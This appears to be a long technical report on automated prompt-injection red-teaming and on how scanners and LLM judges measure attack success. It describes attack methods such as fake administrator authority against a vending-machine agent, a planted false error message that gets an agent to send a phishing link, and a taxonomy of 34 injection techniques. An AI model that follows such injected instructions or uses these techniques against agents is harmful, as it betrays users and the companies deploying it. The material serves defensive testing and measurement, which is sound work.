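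OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%, according to OpenAI's web post *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of this gap arose because GPT-Red could test drafts on the target before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could also test drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not.

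GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then used its attack on the real agent. It pretended to be a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also achieved its other two goals by having the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and by cancelling another customer's order.

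### Using the attacks to harden a model

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so other companies cannot run it against their own email assistants. OpenAI uses it mainly to produce training data. The company has trained its production models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the post. It then used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6.

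GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so this is weak evidence of how it would fare against a different attacker. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on whole scenarios and classes of successful attack withheld from training. It resisted these far less often, with success rates ranging from just over 50% to 89%, although errors in the automatic grading account for some of the failures.

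Google also runs automated attackers against its own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates Gemini with attacks that adapt to each version. One attacker is a modified version of TAP, according to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. It has access only to the target's text output, while another attacker can also use the target's probability scores.

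OpenAI updated Atlas, its browser agent, after an earlier automated red team found a new class of prompt injection. The company describes this as a continuing cycle and hopes to find attacks and release defences before criminals use the same methods.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic also warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks, as Damianakis and Psounis report. Anthropic's adaptive tests for coding and computer use deliberately favour the attacker, so their results help find remaining weaknesses but don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed.

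### Why the laboratories want varied attacks

Rewarding an attacker only for success encourages it to repeat whatever has worked before. In early experiments with one defender, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained it against many defenders with different strengths. An attack that beat one defender often failed against another, so GPT-Red had to look for each defender's weaknesses.

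The reward described for GPT-Red contains no bonus for variety. An earlier OpenAI system, the subject of *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewarded attacks that differed in style or tactics. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the red-teaming system for Gemini 4 also earns a reward for new techniques, but not for new wordings of an old one.

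Variety matters when attacks are used for training because a model learns to resist the attacks it is trained on. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added machine-generated attacks to a model's training, most of them built on two templates. This made the model slightly worse at resisting an unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

After Anthropic trained early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise prompt injections in tool results, they became more likely to follow instructions in text that users pasted into the chat.

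The variety of attacks a tool tries also affects how secure a model appears. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. It resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique, planting text that imitates a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also use that technique, but it evidently didn't do so often or well enough to match that result.

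Rewarding variety is difficult because, if a program measures it by comparing words, an attacker model can score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the start. Using several attacker models is simpler. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

### A list of 34 techniques

Damianakis and Psounis propose measuring variety by technique coverage, the share of known ways to build an attack with which a tool has succeeded at least once. Their tool, AutoPI, uses their taxonomy, PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how an attacker constructs the text, regardless of what the attacker wants or where the text appears.

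| What the attacker manipulates | Example in a planted email | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the text reads as an instruction | The request claims to override the employee's | 7 |
| Where the text seems to come from | The request imitates an error message from a tool | 5 |
| How easy the text is to read | The request is in code or another language | 8 |
| The reason to comply | The sender claims authority or urgency | 7 |
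| The situation | The request is part of a story or game | 4 |
| The form of the reply | The email dictates how the answer must begin | 3 |

The 34 techniques divide further into 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI can use up to three phases on each scenario:

- It can first try a seed, a fixed injection that has worked elsewhere.
- To explore, it has a language model write one short injection for each sub-technique.
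- To exploit, it reworks injections that failed. A judging model gives the likely reason for each failure, and the writing model tries another version in the same style.

The writing model also gets the document that will surround the injection, so it can match the style. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise a web article for a colleague, and the attacker wants the agent to send that colleague a phishing link. In the article, AutoPI planted a false error message saying that the agent could send the link instead of the summary. This worked on the seventh attempt.

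AutoPI normally stops at the first success in a scenario. A tester who wants several different attacks on the same task can let it continue until the budget runs out.

### Comparing attackers at equal cost

Damianakis and Psounis compared two versions of AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo. The Full version explores every sub-technique and reworks each failure three times, for up to 529 attempts per scenario. The Seed-Exploit version only reworks the seed.

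The researchers set the budgets by the computing that the Full version used, including any training. Counting attempts would have been misleading because an attempt by PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies, takes over 20 times as much computing as one by AutoPI. PIMiner was allowed 32 attempts per scenario and CtH 41. The success rates below are the share of scenarios (949 or very nearly that many) that each attacker broke at least once within its budget.

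| Attacker | Training before the attack | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | Reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI Seed-Exploit | None | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | Builds a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI Full | None | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| Fixed injection | None | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |

The target was Qwen3.6-35B. The third rival, AutoDojo, covered 21 techniques but does not support AgentDojo's hardest domain, so its success rate is not comparable with the others.

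One version of AutoPI covered 31 techniques but broke about half as many scenarios as CtH. The other version had a higher success rate but covered only 20 techniques. A tester has to decide whether coverage or success rate matters more, or pay to run both. CtH was very effective with a narrow range of techniques. Over 99% of its successful injections included some claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation to comply.

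The comparison probably understates the computing time CtH needs. Its developers did not report how long training took, so Damianakis and Psounis measured a single training stage and estimated 78 hours on one graphics processor, which they treat as a minimum.

The coverage figures come from a separate test in which the rival attackers had larger budgets. They also favour AutoPI because it writes its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to score it. To reduce this bias, the researchers labelled every successful injection by its text alone, ignoring the technique the attacker had intended. They also compared the attackers on equal numbers of successes. With 98 each, AutoPI Full covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller gap than the original 31 to 22.

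AutoPI's advantage was also less clear on IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios from the contest that OpenAI used for GPT-Red. AutoPI Full broke 14 scenarios, CtH 15 and PIMiner 16. Nobody has yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks to find out whether their wider coverage makes the model more robust.

The researchers also replayed AutoPI's successful injections against three defences that restrict what an agent can do, and between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. AutoPI did not revise its attacks for these defences, so the risk could be higher. Attackers who adapted to twelve other defences defeated most of them.

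### A target that rarely fails

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small hosted model, was much harder to break than Qwen3.6-35B. The fixed injection succeeded in 4 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios. CtH and PIMiner each succeeded in 5, and AutoPI Full succeeded in 6 with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The paper's abstract reports that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of only one or two scenarios. The attackers did not have equal budgets in this test either.

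AutoPI's successes came from five of the six classes in its taxonomy, compared with four for CtH. With so few successes, one more could change the order.

Haiku 5.5 may be that robust, but the attacker could also have been too weak. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write every injection, and the researchers did not try a stronger model. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, a better attacker model raised TAP's task-universal success rate against GPT-5 almost twelvefold, a bigger effect than against Qwen3-4B. A company that gets a result like 6 out of 97 for its own assistant should repeat the search with a stronger attacker model before relying on it.

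## How a scanner decides whether an attack succeeded

The count of 6 successes in 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5 is only as reliable as the oracle, the check that decides whether each attack succeeded. In that test, a program examined the agent's simulated data, so errors are unlikely. Many scanners rely on weaker evidence, and some only search the reply for certain words.

The most certain way to tell whether an attack succeeded is to check what the application did. The next most certain is to plant secrets, which show where data went. Classifiers, LLM judges and text matches are less certain because they usually examine only the reply.

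### Checking the application's state

If the attacker's goal in AgentDojo is to send out a document, for example, the benchmark's program can check the simulated mailbox for a message with the right recipient and contents. The agent's reply to the user doesn't affect the result, so the attack succeeds even if the agent claims to have refused after sending the document, and a promise to send it isn't enough.

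Some oracles check the agent's tool calls instead of the final state. A careful tester records both, because either can be misleading on its own. A tool call shows only what the agent requested, and the mail server might still reject the message. If the assistant sends a document and then deletes the copy from its sent folder, the mailbox may look normal, but a log of tool calls would show both steps.

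Each check detects only the outcome its author anticipated. A program that searches outgoing mail for the payroll file will miss an email that contains a contract instead. Some goals are also hard to check with a program. In IPI Arena, according to Damianakis and Psounis, each scenario has up to four criteria. A program checks the tool calls, while an LLM judge mostly assesses whether the agent concealed the injection and the harmful action from the user. A scenario counts as broken only if the attack meets every criterion, so one wrong verdict from the judge can cause a successful attack to be recorded as a failure.

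### Planted secrets and callbacks

A tester who cannot inspect the application's data can still search the replies for a planted secret, such as a random string placed in a confidential document or the system prompt. To detect data that leaves by another route, the tester can give each attack its own web address on a server that records requests. A request to that address, called a callback, shows that something opened it.

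The planted string must not appear in the attack prompt, or the model may just repeat it from there. Callbacks need a similar precaution, since a mail filter that opens links to check for malware could trigger one even if the assistant did nothing.

A firewall can block the callback even when the model has followed the attacker's instruction, so the lack of a callback does not show that the assistant resisted the attack.

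### Judging the reply

A trained classifier sorts text into categories it has learned from labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, classifies text as safe or unsafe. Classifiers are fast, but they may miss kinds of harm that were not in their training data.

An LLM judge is a general model with written instructions for deciding whether an attack worked. It can take account of a company's own rules, which matters because a reply may be acceptable in one product but not in another. But it may refuse to assess harmful material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compared six evaluation methods, used an uncensored model as the judge to avoid such refusals.

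A scanner that uses text matching may count an attack as successful if the model's response contains a forbidden phrase or lacks the usual refusal phrases.

| Oracle | Python runs without isolation | Planted email sends out a document | System prompt leaks | Abusive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or tool calls | Detects a test file created outside the permitted area | Detects the message and its recipient | Misses it, unless the assistant sends the prompt somewhere | Misses it |
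| Planted secret or callback | Detects code that contacts the tester's server, if the network allows it | Detects a marked document on arrival | Detects an exact copy of the marker | Misses it |
| Trained classifier | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Detects the kinds of abuse it was trained on |
| LLM judge | Needs the execution log | Needs the log or the outgoing mail | Can recognise a paraphrase if it has the original | Can apply the company's rules, with some errors |
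| Text match | Finds an expected result, which the model may have invented | Finds a claim to have sent the document, true or false | Finds exact passages | Finds listed words, even in a harmless quotation |

An LLM judge's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it receives. For example, a judge given only the assistant's reply cannot verify whether a document left the company. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, gave its judge execution logs as well as final responses. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were false alarms.

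### Four scanners in 2024

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu tested how often scanners misjudged whether an attack had succeeded. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 attack prompts, more than two-thirds of them from garak.

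They then labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand and compared these labels with the scanners' verdicts to calculate a margin of error for each success rate. The table shows some of the results. ASR (attack success rate) is the share of attempts that the scanner counted as successful.

| Scanner and type of attack | Prompts | Mistral Small: ASR and margin | GPT-4o: ASR and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
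| garak, jailbreaks | 802 | 59% ± 16.3 | 55% ± 16.8 |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 25% ± 13.2 | 11% ± 13.2 |
| PyRIT, jailbreaks | 310 | 30% ± 15.8 | 9% ± 8.9 |
| Giskard, jailbreaks | 90 | 18% ± 7.2 | 8% ± 3.1 |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 251 | 47% ± 12.1 | 49% ± 14.3 |
| CyberSecEval, harmful or insecure code | 757 | 14% ± 19.0 | 20% ± 19.8 |

In three of these twelve results, the margin is larger than the success rate. The largest margin in the study was 26.4 points, for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R, where its reported success rate was 23%. Brokman and colleagues equate this margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Some of their other margins are below 0.1%, which may be a mistake in the units.

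The four scanners' jailbreak success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 8% to 55%. The scanners differed in both their prompts and their oracles, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from each.

One of Giskard's errors came from a rule that treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal. When a jailbreak told the model to play an unrestricted character, the model replied that it was willing to produce unethical content, and Giskard recorded the attack as a failure.

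PyRIT's LLM judge made a different mistake, scoring a successful attack as a failure. The attack asked for two answers to the same question, one ordinary and one unrestricted. The model refused in the first answer and gave the forbidden advice in the second. The judge noted that the second answer provided information, but it treated any refusal as a failed attack.

Overall, the LLM judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable than the fixed rules in garak and CyberSecEval. The researchers labelled only responses with a clear outcome, which probably made every tool's verdicts look more reliable than they would be in an ordinary scan.

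The tools have changed a great deal since the study, which used garak 0.9 and a development version of PyRIT 0.2. By late 2026 the current releases were garak 0.17 and PyRIT 1.1, so the study's error rates are a poor basis for choosing a scanner today. More recent studies show that automated oracles in general still make serious mistakes.

### Eight verdicts on the same replies

Oracles sometimes disagree about what counts as success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight oracles on the same 1,040 replies, which two older Llama models had produced under GCG attacks. One of the researchers labelled every reply and found 48 real successes, a rate of 4.6%. The attack success rates measured by the oracles ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% for the two models.

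| Oracle | Real successes missed, of 48 | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Text match for refusals | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The other four oracles were LLM judges. A judge that had to answer yes or no according to stated criteria came closest to the human labels. The text match did better than two of the three trained classifiers, but it may do worse with newer models, which can decline a request without using a stock phrase.

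OpenAI Moderation assesses the reply without the request. It flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons, which is an error by any standard. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. Those misses result from using the classifier for something it was not designed to detect.

In other cases, reasonable people could disagree. When one model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best LLM judge treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues' standard depends on the topic. A reply about weapons or hacking counts as a successful attack if it gives steps, even if they would not work, while a fake news reply must be capable of causing harm.

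The choice of oracle can also change which model appears safer. OpenAI Moderation put the attack success rate at 7.7% for Llama 3 and 3.5% for Llama 2, while the HarmBench classifier put it at 1.9% and 4.4%. Human labels showed little difference between the two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a larger reversal. With a rule-based oracle, a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

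Even with the same judge, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the threshold for success. One LLM judge in Wan and colleagues' study rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting a rating of 3 or more as a success gave an ASR of 4.6%, but counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. A scan report should therefore state the judge's model, instructions and threshold. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm.

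### Why most reported successes can be false

An oracle can be right most of the time and still produce a report with many false alarms. Suppose a scanner makes 10,000 attempts against the email assistant and 1% of them succeed. The oracle flags 90% of the successful attempts (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the failed ones unflagged (its specificity).

| | Oracle reports success | Oracle reports failure | Total |
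|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Attack failed | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 reported successes are real, which gives the oracle a precision of about 15%. Precision is low because failed attacks outnumber successful ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the failures produces more false reports of success than correct ones.

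If 30% of the attempts succeeded, the same oracle would flag 2,700 real successes and 350 false ones, a precision of 89%. An oracle that works well on a vulnerable application can therefore become almost useless once developers fix most of the faults.

The effect appears in Wan and colleagues' data too. The text match wrongly counted only 2.7% of the failed attacks as successes, but those errors made up 40% of the successes it reported.

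*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated evaluator against 600 jailbreak attempts that its team had labelled by hand. The evaluator flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If 1% of attempts succeeded, about a quarter of its flags would be correct at those error rates. The evaluator missed a third of the jailbreaks about biology but 11.4% of those about cyberattacks, so a single overall error rate can hide a weakness in one subject. The labellers were experts in red teaming but not in the subjects, and may have made mistakes too.

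### How 312 failures became 19

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) looked for requests that a model refuses in one form but answers in another. They started with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used a program to create 1,836 variations by replacing words, paraphrasing or changing the group of people mentioned. They sent the originals and variations to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

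Three automated judges classified each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and the majority vote set the final label. This produced 312 apparent failures, in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a variation. Three researchers reviewed all of them and confirmed only 19, or 6.1%.

The judges did not cause all the false alarms. In 159 of the 312 cases, the variation had lost the harmful intent of the original, so the model may have been right to answer. For example, a paraphrase could turn a request to forge an invoice into a question about how to recognise a forged one. The intent was unclear in another 47 cases, and the reviewers could not agree on 18.

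That left 135 cases in which the intent was unclear or still harmful. The reviewers found that the model had not really complied in 94 of these and had complied in 19. They could not reach a clear verdict on the other 22.

In a sample of 150 variations from the whole set, 89% kept their harmful intent. Among the variations that seemed to succeed as attacks, only 28% did. A model is more likely to answer a request that has accidentally become harmless, so a search for successful attacks tends to pick out the broken tests. A scanner's developers therefore need to check the prompts that appear to succeed, not just typical ones.

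The researchers also sent each of the 312 variations four more times, and about 80% of the new replies again counted as compliance. Most of the apparent failures were therefore repeatable, even though only 6.1% were real. Rerunning a test can rule out a chance reply, but it does not correct a faulty prompt or a judge that repeats the same mistake.

The 19 confirmed failures are still important. In all five runs, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another. There may be more failures, because the researchers reviewed only the replies that the judges had flagged.

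### Judges and unusual replies

Developers usually test an LLM judge or classifier on a fixed set of replies and report high agreement with people. Agreement may be lower on replies produced by an attack, which can be quite unlike those in the test set, such as garbled text or an answer that starts to comply and then changes the subject. It may also vary with the writing style of the model being scanned and with the type of harm, since some kinds are harder to recognise than others.

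*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges under these conditions, using replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many of the judges' accuracy scores were close to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem.

This finding covers only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers labelled no others. They left out the many replies that the judge had passed as harmless, most of them correctly. Accuracy in a normal scan, which includes those replies, would probably be much higher. But a scan report lists the flagged replies, and a second automated judge was little help in separating the real successes from the false ones among them.

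Using several judges did not help much either. For some requests, the judges almost always agreed and were still wrong. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

A judge's errors can inflate the measured success rate of an attack that makes many attempts. If a scanner stops at the first reply the judge flags, the chance of stopping at a false alarm grows with every attempt. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, samples up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

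### Recovering the true rate

A tester who knows an oracle's error rates can use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, first published in 1978, to estimate the true success rate without reviewing every reply. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this estimator to LLM judges.

The share of attempts that an oracle flags is

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

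The first part is the real successes and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the oracle flagged 585 of 10,000 attempts, or 5.85%, so the true rate is

(0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01

This recovers the true rate of 1%, but it does not show which 90 of the 585 flags are real. A team that wants to fix the faults still has to review the flags, by hand or with a more reliable oracle. That review cannot find the 10 successes the first oracle missed.

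The estimate is also very sensitive to small errors in specificity when successes are rare. If the real specificity is 95%, a tester who assumes 95.5% will estimate a true success rate of about 1.6%, one who assumes 94.5% will estimate about 0.4%, and one who assumes 94% will get a negative number. To measure a specificity of 95% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, a tester would need to label about 7,300 failed attacks by hand, which is more than any study described here labelled.

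*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction for judge error becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If its sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero. Error rates measured on one model's responses apply to another's only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good reason to doubt that.

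A report of no successful attacks can be uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that handle customer transactions. The paper argues that when such a judge flags nothing, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

A scanner can depend less on the judge by using a program to check for violations wherever possible. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of their task, first counts the violations that a program can verify and then has a judge review the remaining runs. Suppose a program confirms that the email assistant sent out a document in 2% of runs, and the judge flags 5% of the rest. The combined rate is 2% + 0.98 × 5%, or 6.9%. The tester can be confident in the first 2%, while the other 4.9% depends on the judge. *ScopeBench*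 reports both the verified minimum and the combined rate, and uses the correction for judge error only as an additional check.

### Replies that mislead the judge

PAIR and similar tools use a judge's score to decide which attack to revise and when to stop, so a target that misleads the judge can also misdirect the search. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proposes this as a defence. When the application identifies a request as malicious, it returns a harmless reply that looks like a successful attack instead of refusing.

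Their method builds the decoy in three steps:

1. A small model writes an opening that sounds willing to help.
2. A program shuffles the words of the request and adds others, and the model expands the result into a passage of about 200 words. The passage stays close to the topic but contains no usable instructions.
3. The model adds a detailed follow-up question, as if it wanted to continue.

Soosahabi and Namsani tested 500 of these decoys on six judges, including classifiers and LLM judges. On average, the judges scored between 43% and 98% of the decoys as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 had the highest error rate, even though it missed only 7% of genuinely harmful replies.

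The researchers then ran PAIR on 50 harmful goals against an older open-weight model, Vicuna, with Llama Guard 3 checking its replies. When the defence answered detected attacks with a plain refusal, PAIR reported 8 successes, of which 5 were real. When the defence used decoys, PAIR reported 43 successes, none of them real. It also stopped after an average of 20 attempts instead of 45, because it counted decoys as successes. Another attack tool, AutoDAN-Turbo, reported only 5 successes against the same model with decoys, none of them real, but used almost its full budget.

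The arithmetic resembles the example of 10,000 attempts, except that the defence now creates false alarms on purpose. Suppose 1,000 attacks would all work on the unprotected model, and the defence catches 95% of them. If the attacker's judge flags 90% of the real successes and 80% of the decoys, it will flag 45 real successes and 760 decoys, so fewer than 6% of its flags will be correct. A stricter judge would flag fewer decoys, but it would probably miss more real successes too.

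A company that installs this defence will also get false results from its own scanner. The scan could report dozens of successful jailbreaks, and engineers might waste days on them. The application should record each decoy in a log that the scanner can read. Users whose harmless requests trigger the defence would also get confident but useless answers. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study this risk, and accept that a clear refusal may be better in a chatbot.

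They also note that the method may not work when an attacker can verify the result directly, for example by obtaining a key. The email assistant could reply that the contract is on its way, and an LLM judge might believe it, but a tester who checks the recipient's mailbox would see that no contract arrived.

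## What repeated trials can and cannot show

A tester can confirm whether the contract arrived by checking the recipient's mailbox, but that result covers only one attempt. The same planted email might fail today and succeed tomorrow. The rest of this section assumes that the oracle is always correct, so all the uncertainty comes from the number and choice of attempts.

### Why the same prompt can fail and then succeed

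The most obvious reason results vary between trials is that the software around the model picks each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. In an agent, a small early difference can lead to a different tool call, whose result becomes part of the model's input for the next step. A prompt can therefore fail several times and succeed later, as NVISO points out.

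At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which removes most of the variation but not always all of it. A hosted service processes many customers' requests together, which can introduce tiny rounding differences that change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable.

The vendor may update a hosted model, or the filters around it, without changing the model's name. The context also changes when new emails reach the inbox, a search returns different documents, or the date in the system prompt changes.

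Sending a planted email 100 times in one afternoon measures the effect of random sampling well, but not the effect of next month's update. If the tester restores the same 20 emails before every attempt, the trials also can't measure the effect of a changing inbox. A tester can reduce these gaps by recording the exact model version, where the vendor provides one, and by varying the other emails.

### What a run of failures shows

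If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail.

The tester usually doesn't know p and has to estimate it. Suppose 300 attempts produce no success. If p were 1%, a run of 300 failures would have a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%, and any higher p would make it even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on p. For n attempts without a success, the bound is the solution of

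(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If the true success rate is at the 1% bound, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts without a success cannot rule out an attack that would probably succeed at least once in 100 emails.

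| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on p | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Even if all ten replies that Garak requests per prompt by default are acceptable, the prompt may therefore still have a substantial chance of succeeding later. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%, a tester needs about 58 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker can make. Each attempt against an agent is a complete run with several model calls, so testing agents this way quickly becomes expensive.

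Limiting the attacker's attempts often takes less work than running more trials. If the company's mail system blocks a sender after five suspicious emails, and the attacker can't switch to another address, 300 test attempts without a successful attack are enough to put the attacker's chance of success below 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the same kind of attack as the tester. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. A testing tool may also store a reply and reuse it whenever the same prompt comes up, in which case 100 results for that prompt come from a single attempt.

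### Why an average can mislead

Suppose a tester runs each of 100 scenarios against the email assistant many times, and 1% of all attempts succeed. Two very different applications could produce this result.

Two sets of 100 scenarios can have the same average attack success rate (ASR) of 1% on a single attempt but very different rates over repeated attempts. If every scenario has a 1% chance of breaking on each independent attempt, ASR@100, the share of scenarios broken at least once within 100 attempts, would be about 63%. If one scenario always breaks and the other 99 never do, ASR@100 would be 1%, and further attempts would not raise it.

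The two applications also need different repairs. Limiting the number of attempts would help a lot in the one where every scenario is slightly vulnerable. It would do nothing for the scenario that breaks on the first attempt in the other, but the developers may be able to find and fix the single fault that causes the failure.

To calculate ASR@k correctly, a tester has to apply the formula to each scenario's own probability and then take the average:

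ASR@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all scenarios i

Putting the average rate into the formula gives the right answer only if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Otherwise the result is too high, because further attempts add little in scenarios where an attack has probably already succeeded.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reports an experiment in which researchers sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 replies to each prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made success less likely for many prompts, but it gave others that had almost never succeeded a small chance, enough to make at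 least one success likely in 49 attempts. A test with one attempt per prompt would have found almost no difference between most of these settings.

The 3/n rule is also less reliable when some scenarios break more easily than others. A tester might run 30 scenarios ten times each, see no success and conclude from 300 clean attempts that the rate is below 1%. But if 5% of the possible scenarios always break, there is a 21% chance (0.95^30) that a random 30 include none of them, and repeating each one ten times doesn't change that. Running 300 different scenarios once each would almost certainly find one. When attempts are limited, new scenarios are therefore more useful than repeats for estimating the average rate. Repeats are necessary for estimating ASR@k, since a single attempt cannot distinguish a scenario that breaks rarely from one that never does.

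### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks of Llama 2 13B. The newer method, Generation Exploitation, changes the model's sampling settings and had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG.

For GCG, the original experimenters optimised a string of tokens for each harmful request over 500 steps and then judged a single reply. For Generation Exploitation, the experimenters collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the final judgement. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing the two attacks this way is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They suggest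 that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search succeeded.

Repeating a request can work even without a jailbreak. In one experiment, researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The best reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who advertises a new attack should show that it beats plain repetition.

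Two success rates are comparable only if they use the same counting rule as well as the same attempt budget. Suppose a scanner tries ten scenarios ten times each and records ten successes, one in each scenario. The success rate is 10% if the tester counts attempts and 100% if the tester counts scenarios broken at least once. Both rates are correct, so a vendor could advertise whichever looks better.

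The goals must match as well. It is probably easier to get the email assistant to mention a salary than to make it send the whole payroll file to a stranger, so a test set full of easy goals will make an application look weak. Some goals may not be harmful at all, and a high success rate on those is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. The 160 requests came from the same study of 17 jailbreaks, which presented them as violations of AI companies' rules, yet one is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and would be fine in two.

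Finally, success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same information. AutoPI receives the user's exact request and, after each attempt, feedback on what the agent did and whether the attack worked. An outsider who emails an attack to a company usually has none of this information. Damianakis and Psounis therefore warn that their success rates, which they report for different limits on the number of attempts, do not estimate the risk from real attackers. The rates can still show which of two models is harder to break if the attacker had the same information about both.

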